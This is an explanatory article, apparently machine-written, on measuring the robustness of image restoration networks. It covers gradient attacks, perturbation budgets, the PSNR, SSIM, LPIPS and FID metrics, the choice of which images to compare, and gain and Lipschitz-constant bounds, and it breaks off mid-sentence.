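# Measuring the robustness of image restoration models

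## What does robustness mean when a model's output is an image?

An image restoration model is a function f, today usually a neural network, that maps a degraded image y to an estimate f(y) of the original image x. Two common restoration tasks are denoising, which removes grain from images such as photographs taken in poor light, and super-resolution, which turns a small image that lacks fine detail, such as a thumbnail, into a larger and sharper one.

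A restoration model is robust if its estimate stays accurate when something disturbs the input y. If a model outputs labels, researchers can test this by counting correct answers. A restored image is rarely exactly right and can be wrong by any amount, so researchers measure robustness with distances between images instead.

### The restoration problem

The usual mathematical description of the damage is

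y = D(x) + n

where D is the degradation, an operation such as blurring or shrinking, and n is random noise. In denoising D does nothing and all the damage sits in n. In super-resolution D blurs the image and throws away most of its pixels, while n is often small or absent. The original x goes by the name of reference image, or ground truth. Researchers normally have it because they manufacture y themselves: they start from a good photograph, degrade it, and train or test the model on the pair. Someone who runs the model on an old family photo has only y.

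Even perfect knowledge of D does not determine x, so mathematicians call the problem ill-posed. Suppose D shrinks an image fourfold in each direction by replacing each 4 × 4 block of pixels with its average. A block of uniform grey at level 100 becomes a single pixel of 100, and so does a checkerboard of 50s and 150s, so the two are indistinguishable in the small image. Noise causes a similar loss in denoising. A pixel that measures 107 may have a true value of 100 with noise of +7, or 110 with noise of −3. The neighbouring pixels narrow the possibilities but do not determine the true value.

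The model fills in detail missing from the damaged image with regularities from its training images. In *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026) study this in blind face restoration, where the model isn't given the mixture of blur, noise, shrinking and compression that damaged the photograph. Several clean faces can explain one such photograph. They warn that a slight change to the input can therefore produce noticeably different facial features, possibly enough to change who the person appears to be.

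### Labels and images

Much of the vocabulary of robustness comes from work on classifiers, and only part of it carries over to image restoration. *Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that an attacker of a classifier wants a perturbation δ that makes the model output a wrong label, while an attacker of an image-to-image model f with input y wants the δ that maximises dist(f(y), f(y+δ)), where dist measures the distance between images. An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails on each image, so researchers can report a success rate or the robust accuracy (the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack). In restoration, researchers must first choose a threshold of unacceptable damage before they can count successful attacks.

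The difference comes from the shape of the functions. A classifier's label is constant over whole regions of input space, so most images have some neighbourhood in which nothing happens. A restoration network outputs continuous values, and for small δ

f(y+δ) − f(y) ≈ J·δ

where J, the Jacobian matrix, lists how far each output pixel moves per unit of change in each input pixel. Unless J·δ happens to be zero, the output moves. Practically every perturbation changes the restored image a little, and only the size of the change tells a researcher anything.

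A restoration can rightly change when its input changes. If the true face had one more wrinkle, y would differ slightly, and f(y) should too. A model that outputs the same grey rectangle for every input is perfectly stable but useless. Hotegni and colleagues therefore require that a small perturbation should not cause a disproportionately large change in the restoration.

Researchers also hold the model's randomness fixed when they compare the two restorations. Many generative restorers start from random numbers, so two runs on the same input y can produce two different faces. A researcher who let the random numbers vary would mistake the resulting differences for sensitivity to the input.

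### Random noise, adversarial perturbations and distribution shift

Random noise does not depend on the model. It may be sensor grain, or values that a researcher draws from a normal or uniform distribution. A denoiser has already learned to remove the noise n in the formula above, so a robustness test adds a further disturbance or raises the noise above the level in the training data.

An adversarial perturbation is the result of a search for the δ of limited size that most damages one model's output. Its direction makes it more damaging than random noise of the same size, and the difference is large because images have many pixels. In a simplified case, some output quantity depends linearly on N input pixels, all with equal strength. Random changes of up to ε per pixel mostly cancel, so their typical total effect grows with the square root of N. Changes of exactly ε, each with the sign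 that pushes the output the same way, add up, so their total effect grows with N. This effect is √(3N) times the typical effect of uniform noise, or about 173 times for a grey image of 100 × 100 pixels. Real networks are not linear, so the figure is only an illustration, but it explains why a test with random noise cannot replace a test with an attack. In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi and colleagues use uniform noise of the same maximum size as a baseline for their attacks.

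Distribution shift is a difference between the images or degradations in a model's training data and those in the inputs it receives in use. The shift can be in D, the noise, or the kind of scene in x. For example, a denoiser trained on light noise may be given images with heavy noise, or a super-resolution network trained on images shrunk by averaging may be given phone photos with an unknown blur. These inputs arise without anyone searching for them, and they may be far from any input that the model handles well.

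The boundary between transformations and perturbations is not sharp. Hotegni and colleagues note that one can write any transformation T(y) that keeps the image size as a perturbation by setting δ = T(y) − y. But this δ is often large, and a guarantee that the output changes by at most some multiple of the size of δ is then very weak.

### Perturbation budgets

An attacker without limits could swap the photograph for another one, so every attack needs a perturbation budget, the largest allowed size of δ in a stated norm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it for classifiers as a set of allowed perturbations, which ought to contain the images that people would regard as similar to the original. No formula delivers that set, and in practice attackers settle for a distance. In their review of 86 papers on attacks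 against models such as autoencoders and super-resolution networks, Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, report that most attacks use a distance metric to limit how much they alter the input. Two norms are common in restoration work:

L∞ budget: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

L2 budget: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ρ

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common choice of ε is 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or 8 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, treating the image as one long list of numbers. Bounding it limits the total squared change, but the attacker can concentrate all of that change in one corner of the image.

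An L2 budget must be converted before it can be compared with an L∞ budget. If each of N pixel values changes by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√N, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) uses this rule to match L2 budgets to L∞ budgets. For a grey image of 100 × 100 pixels and ε = 8 grey levels, the matching L2 radius is 800. But that radius also allows nine pixels to change from black to white, which the L∞ budget does not. An L2 radius is also hard to interpret without the image size, because 800 spread evenly over an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels changes each pixel by less than one grey level.

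### The iterative gradient attack

Finding the worst δ inside the budget is a maximisation problem with thousands of unknowns. The standard method climbs towards the maximum along the gradient, which is computed by backpropagation, as in training. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which takes a single step of full size. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split that step into many small ones, a method usually abbreviated to I-FGSM. Both methods were developed for classifiers. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, adapted I-FGSM to super-resolution. For a restoration model under an L∞ budget, I-FGSM runs as follows.

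1. Compute the clean output f(y) and keep it. Start the search at y₀, which is y plus a small random offset inside the budget.
2. Run the model on the current input yₖ and compute the output distance ‖f(yₖ) − f(y)‖₂.
3. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to every pixel of yₖ.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed small step s in the direction of the gradient's sign: yₖ + s·sign(gradient).
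5. Clip. A pixel that has strayed more than ε from its value in y goes back to the edge of the budget, and a pixel outside the legal range from 0 to 1 goes back inside. The result is yₖ₊₁.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times. The last input is y+δ, and f(y+δ) is the attacked output.

Taking the sign in step 4 keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down and discards how strongly it matters. For a linear function, this is optimal under an L∞ limit, because each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, and a smaller change would have less effect.

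The random offset in step 1 is needed because the attack maximizes an output distance. At the clean input, the two outputs are identical, so the distance is zero, its minimum. The gradient of half the squared distance, Jᵀ(f(yₖ) − f(y)), is also zero there, and so is its sign, so without the offset the search would never leave its starting point. Taken literally, the update rule in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution* starts from the clean image, but a working program needs a nonzero offset. Attacks on classifiers do not have this problem, because the usual classification loss already has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

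Step size and step count affect whether clipping to the budget ε changes anything. In their super-resolution attack, Choi and colleagues take 50 steps of ε/50 each. At ε = 8/255, each step is 0.16 of a grey level, and a pixel reaches the limit only if the gradient has the same sign at all 50 steps. A search that takes these steps from the clean image cannot exceed the budget, so clipping to ε has no effect. Kurakin and colleagues move each pixel by one grey level per step and take the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is ten steps for ε = 8. A pixel can therefore reach the limit after eight steps, and clipping then stops it from moving further in the last two.

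Searches of this kind are called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each iteration takes a step, then projects the result back onto the set of allowed perturbations. For an L∞ budget, the projection is the clip in step 5. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the program shrinks δ to length ρ whenever it is longer. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from random points inside the budget and restart it many times, since a single run may end at a low local maximum.

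The damage the search finds is a lower bound on the worst possible damage. From experiments with classifiers on small images, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no method using only gradients will find much worse perturbations than PGD does, though they concede that isolated ones may exist. An attack with too few steps or a bad starting point makes a model look more robust than it is. The attack as described requires access to the network's weights, but attackers without that access can estimate the gradient from outputs alone. SPSA, which Hotegni and colleagues use, estimates it from the outputs for randomly perturbed inputs.

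### PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID

The attack above uses L2 distance between outputs, but reports of the results mostly use four other measures. PSNR and SSIM are similarity scores, which rise as two images become more alike, while LPIPS and FID are distances, which fall.

| Measure | What it compares | Range | Closer images give |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Two images, pixel by pixel | 0 dB to infinity for 8-bit images | Higher values |
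| SSIM | Two images, window by window | −1 to 1 | Higher values |
| LPIPS | Two images, through a network's features | 0 upwards | Lower values |
| FID | Two sets of images | 0 upwards | Lower values |

**PSNR**, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the mean squared pixel error on a decibel scale. For images a and b with N pixel values each,

MSE = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(L² / MSE) = 20·log₁₀(L / √MSE)

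where L is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. Suppose b differs from a by one grey level in every pixel. Each squared difference is 1, the mean is 1, and the PSNR is 20·log₁₀(255) = 48.13 dB. Ten grey levels in every pixel cost another 20 dB and leave 28.13 dB. A perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels cannot push the PSNR between clean and attacked inputs below 30.07 dB. Identical images have an MSE of zero and an infinite PSNR.

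PSNR depends only on the total squared error. In an image of 100 × 100 pixels, one pixel that is off by 100 grey levels gives an MSE of 10,000/10,000 = 1, and therefore a PSNR of 48.13 dB, the same as when every pixel is off by one grey level. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) attributes PSNR's weak agreement with human opinion to this pixel-wise calculation.

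**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in a small window that slides over both images. With μ₁ and μ₂ for the mean brightness in the window, σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations and σ₁₂ for the covariance, the value for one window is

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

and the score for the image is the average over all windows. The left-hand factors compare brightness. The right-hand factors combine contrast, the amount of variation, with structure, which is whether the pixels vary together. The constants C₁ = (0.01·L)² and C₂ = (0.03·L)² prevent division by values near zero. *Hitchhiker's Guide to Super-Resolution* (2022) gives a more general form with an exponent on each of the three components; the formula here sets all exponents to 1. A score of 1 occurs only for identical images, and negative values,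 which require patterns that vary in opposite directions, are rare.

The same disturbance lowers SSIM far more in some places than in others. On a perfectly flat patch of sky, where σ₁ and σ₁₂ are zero, independent noise with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels lowers the contrast and structure part to 58.5/(64 + 58.5), about 0.48. On foliage with a standard deviation of 40, the same noise leaves it at about 0.98. Brightness behaves similarly. A shift from grey level 100 to 101 barely lowers the score, while a shift from 1 to 2 lowers the brightness factor to 0.91. This mimics human vision, which is more sensitive to relative changes than to absolute ones.

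Two papers can both report SSIM but compute it slightly differently. Venkataramanan and colleagues compare public implementations and find that they use different windows and treat image borders differently, and that only some shrink large images before comparing them. The version they describe as recommended uses an 11 × 11 pixel window with Gaussian weights. Data without a fixed maximum value, such as many medical scans, also require a choice of L, the data range in the SSIM formula. For such data, *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024) sets L to the range that the two compared images span together, so L can differ between pairs.

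**LPIPS**, the learned perceptual image patch similarity, replaces pixels by the features that a neural network computes from them. It comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Both images go through a network that has already learned another task, usually classification. At each layer l and each position p the network yields a list of feature values, which the method scales to length 1. With aₗₚ and bₗₚ for these scaled lists,

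LPIPS(a, b) = Σₗ meanₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ)‖²

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the weights wₗ determine how much each feature counts. To fit the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human answers to the question which of two altered patches looked closer to an original, and trained on part of them. In their standard variant the network itself stays as it was and only the weights adapt, 1,472 numbers in the case of the VGG network. LPIPS values from VGG and from the smaller AlexNet sit on different scales, and a report has to name the network.

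LPIPS responds to changes in edges and textures that its neural network's layers detect. Blur is the standard example, since it changes pixel values only slightly but makes an image look very different. Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, it has its own weaknesses and can mislead, as other image distances can.

**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, does not compare individual images at all. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, devised it to judge generators of new images, for which no reference image exists. Each image of a set goes through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and a late layer supplies a list of features. From all the lists together one computes the mean m and the covariance matrix S, which records how the features vary and which of them vary together. For two sets,

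FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A low value means that the restored images, as a population, have feature statistics like those of real photographs. Heusel and colleagues show that the value rises steadily as they add noise or blur to a set.

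FID does not compare each output with its original. If a face restorer shuffled its outputs so that each person received someone else's restored face, the set of outputs would be the same and the FID would not change. FID therefore measures the realism of a collection of images, and it needs a large collection. Heusel and colleagues use 50,000 images to estimate a generator's statistics.

### Restoration quality and robustness

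All four measures are mainly used to grade restorations of undisturbed inputs, and a model that scores well on those can still be unstable. Suppose a blur reduces a fine checkerboard pattern to a tenth of its contrast and leaves the rest of the image alone. A model that inverts the blur exactly must multiply that pattern by ten. On noise-free inputs it recovers x perfectly, with infinite PSNR, an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0. If the same checkerboard is added to y at plus and minus one grey level, the PSNR between the clean and disturbed inputs is 48.13 dB, and the change is too small to see. The output, however, changes by ten grey levels in every pixel, and the PSNR between the two restorations is 28.13 dB.

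Hotegni and colleagues point out that, for learned restorers, PSNR, LPIPS and FID assess a reconstruction or a distribution of images and do not directly measure input sensitivity. This limitation comes from what is compared, not from the formulas. PSNR measures restoration quality when it compares f(y) with x, and stability when it compares f(y) with f(y+δ), as in the checkerboard example.

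## Which two images should be compared?

An attack on a restoration model leaves a researcher with the reference image x, the clean output f(y) and the attacked output f(y+δ). Published studies build three measures of robustness from these images:

output shift = ‖f(y+δ) − f(y)‖

attacked error = ‖f(y+δ) − x‖

PSNR drop = PSNR(f(y), x) − PSNR(f(y+δ), x)

Output shift is how much the attack changed the restored image, whether or not the change made it less accurate. Attacked error is the distance between the restored image and the true image after the attack. PSNR drop is how much accuracy the restoration lost because of the attack, in decibels. Suppose a pixel has a true value of 100 and the model restores it as 90. The output shift is 10 whether an attack moves the output to 80, which doubles the error, or to 100, which eliminates it.

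### The choices in published studies

Choi and colleagues' super-resolution attack maximises the output shift, which they report as the PSNR between the clean and attacked outputs. Neither step uses the reference image, so the test also works on images that have none, such as an old family photo. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2022) takes the largest squared output shift within an L2 budget and averages it over many inputs. It studies a model's sensitivity, which is a property of f and does not depend on the true image. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) divides the output shift by the size of the input change, which gives the model's gain.

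In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use attacked error, defining robustness as how well a denoiser recovers the true image from an attacked input. They report PSNR against the reference for both ordinary noisy inputs and attacked ones, so readers can calculate the drop. Their attack maximises ‖f(y+δ) − x‖², whose gradient at the clean input is 2Jᵀ(f(y) − x). This gradient is normally nonzero because the clean restoration is imperfect, so the search can start from the clean input without a random offset.

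Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, also use attacked error. They study networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements, as in MRI and CT. For some classical reconstruction methods, mathematicians can prove a guarantee of the form

‖x − f(y)‖ ≤ C·η

where η is the size of the measurement noise and C is a small constant. The guarantee concerns the distance to the truth, so Genzel and colleagues measure that distance for the networks too. They divide it by ‖x‖ and plot it against the relative noise level. The left end of each curve, where the noise is zero, is the clean error ‖f(y) − x‖, and the rest shows how the error grows.

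### How the distances are related

The difference between the attacked output and the reference splits into two parts:

f(y+δ) − x = [f(y+δ) − f(y)] + [f(y) − x]

The length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, which is the triangle inequality. Therefore

‖f(y+δ) − x‖ ≤ ‖f(y+δ) − f(y)‖ + ‖f(y) − x‖

or, in words, attacked error is at most output shift plus clean error. Equality holds when the attack pushes the output directly away from the reference. The same argument gives a lower limit: attacked error is at least the difference between output shift and clean error.

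Suppose the clean error is 5 grey levels and the output shift is 12, both measured as the square root of the MSE. The attacked error then lies between 7 and 17 grey levels, or a PSNR between 31.2 and 23.5 dB. If the shift is at right angles to the clean error, the attacked error is √(5² + 12²) = 13 grey levels, or 25.9 dB.

The inequality holds for L2 distance and RMS error, but not for MSE or PSNR. When the two parts point in the same direction, the attacked MSE in this example is 17² = 289, while the separate MSEs add up to only 25 + 144 = 169. Combining published PSNR values therefore requires converting them to RMS errors first. LPIPS is a sum of squared feature differences, so the inequality holds only for its square root.

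The inequality also limits how inaccurate a result can be when an attack maximises one distance and the researcher reports another. If an attack finds the largest possible output shift S, the attacked error at that point is at least S minus the clean error. No perturbation within the budget can produce an attacked error above S plus the clean error. The reported attacked error is therefore below the largest possible one by at most twice the clean error, a bound that is tighter for more accurate models.

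Yan and colleagues use the same decomposition to train denoisers. Their training loss is a weighted sum of the squared error without an attack and the squared change in output that an attack causes. If both are small, the error under attack must also be small.

### Why low output shift is not enough

A model that returns the same mid-grey image for every input has an output shift of zero under any attack, and the PSNR between its clean and attacked outputs is infinite. Its PSNR drop is also zero, because the attack cannot change its output. Of the three measures, only attacked error shows that the model is useless. On a photograph whose pixel values are spread evenly from black to white, its RMS error is about 74 grey levels, or a PSNR of 10.8 dB.

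The grey image is an extreme case, but training can lead towards it. Yan and colleagues warn that if the output shift has too much weight in their loss, the denoiser may learn to return a constant. A milder example is bicubic interpolation, which enlarges an image by making each new pixel a fixed weighted sum of its neighbours. Choi and colleagues found it much more robust than the neural networks they attacked, although it enlarges clean images less well.

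### When the rankings disagree

The ranking of two models with realistic scores can also change with the measure. Suppose an attack lowers model A's score against the reference from 34 to 27 dB, and model B's from 28 to 26 dB.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean PSNR | 34 dB | 28 dB |
| Attacked PSNR | 27 dB | 26 dB |
| PSNR drop | 7 dB | 2 dB |
| Clean error, in RMS grey levels | 5.1 | 10.2 |
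| Attacked error, in RMS grey levels | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| Possible output shift, in RMS grey levels | 6.3 to 16.5 | 2.6 to 22.9 |

Model A has the smaller attacked error, and model B has the smaller drop. The two ranges in the last row follow from the triangle inequality. Because they overlap, the PSNR values against the reference do not determine which model has the smaller output shift.

Someone who needs a good image even under attack should choose model A. B loses less mainly because it had less to lose. From the definition of PSNR,

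PSNR drop = 20·log₁₀(attacked error / clean error)

so the drop is a ratio, and an accurate model has a small denominator. Suppose an attack shifts the outputs of two models by 8 grey levels each, at right angles to their clean errors. If the clean error is 5, the attacked error is 9.4 and the drop is 5.5 dB. If the clean error is 10, the attacked error is 12.8 and the drop is only 2.1 dB. The attack did the same thing to both outputs, but the drop makes the more accurate model look far more fragile.

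Reporting PSNR for both clean and attacked inputs avoids most of this trouble, because readers can see how well the model performs before and after the attack. Output shift remains useful when there is no reference image, or when the goal is to measure sensitivity itself.

### Perturbations that only add noise or brightness

In denoising, y = x + n, so the attacked input is x + n + δ and the model receives a total noise of n + δ. If n has an RMS size of 25 grey levels and δ adds 5 in the same direction, the total is 30. A denoiser trained only on noise up to 25 may fail because there is too much noise, so the failure is little evidence of how it responds to a cleverly chosen pattern.

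Brightness causes a different problem. If δ adds 5 grey levels to every pixel, the input looks like a slightly brighter photograph. A good denoiser returns a restoration that is also 5 grey levels brighter, since nothing in the input shows that the scene was darker. Despite this shift, the restored image contains no visible noise or false detail.

Yan and colleagues exclude such brightness changes with a zero-mean constraint. The attack may only use perturbations that satisfy

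‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ and (1/N) Σ δᵢ = 0

The zero-mean constraint matches the usual assumption that natural noise averages to zero. After each gradient step, the program subtracts the mean of δ from every pixel of δ, then shrinks δ if it is longer than ρ. For example, a perturbation of +6, +2 and −2 on three pixels has a mean of 2 and becomes +4, 0 and −4. If that is twice the allowed length, shrinking gives +2, 0 and −2, whose mean is still zero. Yan and colleagues prove that these two operations, in this order, give the nearest perturbation that meets both conditions. Finally, the program clips y+δ to the legal pixel range, which can make the mean of δ slightly nonzero where the image is nearly black or white.

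A perturbation with zero mean can still raise the noise level, so Yan and colleagues also cap the total noise level. To test at a noise level of 25 with an attack of size 5, they start from random noise with a standard deviation of 20 and then add δ. By the triangle inequality, the total is at most about 25. If δ is uncorrelated with the random noise, the total is only √(20² + 5²) ≈ 20.6. They compare the restoration of this attacked image with that of an image with ordinary random noise at level 25, so extra noise cannot explain a lower PSNR on the attacked image. The PSNR drop is therefore the difference in PSNR between the restorations of two separately made noisy versions of a photograph, not between those of y and y+δ.

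Their results contain a small reversal like that of models A and B. On colour photographs with a total noise level of 25 and an attack of size 3, a normally trained denoiser scores 31.25 dB on random noise and 28.93 dB under attack. The same network trained only on attacked images scores 30.64 and 28.81 dB. The normally trained denoiser has the smaller error under attack, but its score drops more, by 2.32 dB compared with 1.83 dB. The difference under attack is only 0.12 dB, and at an attack size of 5 the denoiser trained on attacked images does better on both measures.

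### When several restorations are valid

A large output shift may also mean that the model has switched from one valid answer to another. Under block averaging, a uniform block of 100s and a checkerboard of 50s and 150s both reduce to a single pixel of 100. If changing the input by one grey level makes a model switch from the uniform block to the checkerboard, the output shifts by about 50 grey levels, or 14.2 dB, yet both restorations are consistent with their inputs. Attacked error does not solve the problem, because it gives a better score to whichever valid answer matches the reference.

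Ohayon and colleagues give a simpler example in their 2022 paper. A point lies somewhere in a disk of radius 1, and the model receives only its horizontal coordinate Y. One family of models keeps Y and guesses the vertical coordinate as

√(1 − Y²)·sin(αY)

Every guess lies inside the disk and has the right horizontal coordinate, so it could be the true point. Moving Y from 0 to 0.03 raises the guess by 0.03 when α = 1, but by almost 1 when α = 50, which takes it from the centre of the disk nearly to its edge.

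A further check helps to separate such switches from outright errors. Suppose the degradation adds no noise, so that y = D(x). A restoration is consistent with its input if degrading it again gives the input back:

D(f(y)) = y

The original image always passes this test, so a restoration that fails it cannot be the original. In practice, researchers measure the distance between D(f(y)) and y and allow a small discrepancy. For super-resolution, they shrink the output to the size of the input and compare the two. According to *Noise Conditional Flow Model for Learning the Super-Resolution Space* (2021), a 2021 super-resolution competition required the PSNR between these two images to exceed 45 dB before a team could win on visual quality and diversity. At 45 dB, the RMS discrepancy is 1.4 grey levels.

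Under attack, the fair comparison is between D(f(y+δ)) and y+δ, the input that the model received. Comparing with y instead can increase the discrepancy by up to the size of δ. If the perturbation is one grey level, a restoration that just meets the 45 dB threshold for y+δ is within 2.4 grey levels of y. If it is 8 grey levels, the discrepancy from y can reach 9.4 grey levels, or 28.6 dB, so a 45 dB threshold would reject restorations that fit their input well.

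Genzel and colleagues used a related check on simulated medical scans made of overlapping ellipses. Under strong attacks, the networks produced false ellipse-shaped features. Genzel and colleagues then gave one network's perturbed measurements to total-variation minimisation, a classical method that looks for an image that fits the measurements and has few changes between neighbouring pixels. This method produced the same false ellipses, so they concluded that the attack had put real features into the measurements, which the network then reconstructed. Much of the high error under attack therefore came from the perturbed measurements.

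A consistent restoration can still be poor. A program that turns every small pixel into a uniform 4 × 4 block is perfectly consistent with block averaging, but its output is a coarse mosaic. A switch between plausible answers can also be harmful. In their 2024 paper, Ohayon and colleagues shrank 1,000 face photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, added noise, and restored them with GFPGAN, a model that produces sharp, realistic faces. They then searched for input changes of at most 16 grey levels that would make a classifier label the restored faces as female. A different classifier that was not used in the attack labelled 63.3% of the clean restorations and 72.2% of the attacked ones as female. Some of the attacked faces had gained make-up or jewellery. These faces could pass for ordinary restorations, but they would mislead anyone who relied on them to describe the person.

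The test D(f(y)) = y doesn't make sense with random noise. In denoising, D does nothing, so only a model that returned its noisy input unchanged would pass. Ohayon and colleagues therefore look at the residual y − f(y), which is what the denoiser removed. In a perfectly consistent restoration, this residual has the same distribution as the real noise and does not depend on the restored image. If the outlines of a face are visible in the residual, the denoiser has removed part of the picture along with the noise.

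A denoiser can have the lowest possible average error and still fail the residual test. For example, if x and n are single numbers, both drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is y/2. Its residual is also y/2, so the estimate and residual are identical even though the real x and n are independent. The residual test can therefore only supplement attacked error.

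## How is the growth of a perturbation turned into one number?

An output shift of 20 grey levels is alarming if the input changed by one grey level, and unremarkable if it changed by 20. Researchers therefore divide the shift by the size of the perturbation that caused it, which gives the gain:

G(y, δ) = ‖f(y+δ) − f(y)‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

The gain is the distance the output moves divided by the distance the input moves, so at a gain of 10 the output moves ten times as far as the input. Hotegni and colleagues use this definition for generative face restorers and hold the random seed fixed.

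A model's gain depends on the perturbation. The exact deblurring model described earlier multiplies a fine checkerboard by ten and leaves other patterns unchanged, so its gain is 10 for a checkerboard perturbation and 1 for a uniform change in brightness. To get a single number for the model, a researcher has to choose a perturbation for each image and then summarise the gains across images.

### Worst-case gain and the Lipschitz constant

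For a single image, the natural choice is the worst perturbation within some radius ρ:

G_ρ(y) = the largest G(y, δ) over all δ with 0 < ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ

The Lipschitz constant K removes both restrictions. It is the largest gain for any perturbation of any size, starting from any input. For every image y and every perturbation δ inside the radius,

G(y, δ) ≤ G_ρ(y) ≤ K

A model with K below 1 is contractive, which means that it shrinks every perturbation.

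A gain is hard to interpret without the size of the perturbation. Suppose an output jumps by 50 grey levels as soon as the input changes by one, then stays there. The gain is 50 for a change of one grey level but only 6.25 for a change of eight. G_ρ, however, never falls as ρ grows, because a larger radius still includes all the smaller perturbations. An attack that always uses the largest allowed perturbation can miss a smaller one with the highest gain.

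For very small perturbations, the output changes by about J·δ, where J is the Jacobian matrix at y. The worst gain is then the spectral norm of J, which is its largest singular value and the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. *LipsAM* (2026), a paper on audio restoration, states that K is the largest spectral norm the Jacobian reaches at any input. The result also holds for networks with ReLU activations, even though these replace negative values with zero and so have kinks where no derivative exists.

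"Any input" includes images that nobody would ask a model to restore, such as television static, and these alone can make K large. Measuring G_ρ on real photographs avoids this problem, but the result covers only the photographs tested.

### Lower bounds from searches

The gain an attack achieves is a lower bound on G_ρ. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true worst case and the attack's result the model's obscurity to that attack. One of their examples is a denoising network that cleans images before a classifier labels them. Against perturbations designed for the classifier alone, the pair was 75% accurate on a set of ImageNet photographs. When Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier as one network, accuracy fell to 0%.

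Random noise gives a weaker lower bound still. Take a linear model with 10,000 input values that amplifies one pattern a hundredfold and halves everything else. Random noise spreads evenly over all 10,000 patterns, so its typical gain is

√((100² + 9,999 × 0.5²) / 10,000) ≈ 1.12

although the worst-case gain is 100. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2023) calculates a "local Lipschitz" value from perturbations such as Gaussian noise. It links higher values to larger reconstruction errors and greater uncertainty, so the value can serve as a warning sign when no reference image exists. As an estimate of the worst case, it is likely to be much too low.

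Power iteration searches more efficiently. It finds the worst direction for very small perturbations at one image, without ever writing out the Jacobian:

1. Start with a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute J·v, the resulting change in the output. Its length is the current estimate.
3. Multiply the result by Jᵀ, which one backpropagation does, and rescale to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

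Each round strengthens the patterns that J amplifies most. If J multiplies one pattern by 10 and another by 1, and v starts as an equal mixture, the estimate is 7.1 at first and 9.9995 after one round. Progress is much slower when the two factors are close. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so it too is a lower bound. It applies only to one image and to tiny perturbations.

*FlowADMM* (2026), which uses a neural network inside an iterative restoration procedure, runs power iteration at inputs from the last 10 of 100 stages of a face-denoising task. Resulting values below 1 would suggest that the procedure is stable. Their distributions have long tails with clear spikes above 1, so the paper's convergence theorem does not cover the network as trained. The paper presents the values as heuristics, not as the network's Lipschitz constant.

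### Upper bounds from the layers

An upper bound on K has to cover perturbations that nobody has tried, so it comes from the network's weights. If one function follows another, their gains multiply at worst. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, applies this to a network of L layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and activations whose own Lipschitz constant is 1, such as ReLU:

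K ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of a layer. In restoration networks most layers are convolutions, which replace each pixel by a weighted sum of its neighbours. Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, use an exact formula for their norm, valid if the image wraps around at its edges. With one channel, a convolution multiplies each spatial frequency by a fixed factor, and the largest factor is the norm. A row of weights −1, 3, −1, for instance, leaves a flat area unchanged and multiplies stripes one pixel wide by 5, so its norm is 5.

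The product is often far above the true constant, because the pattern that one layer amplifies most may not be the one that the next layer amplifies most. Suppose one layer multiplies horizontal stripes by 10 and vertical stripes by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 100.

Activations add to the slack. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product allows for any activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the slopes of ReLU lie between 0 and 1. Consider a small network that computes

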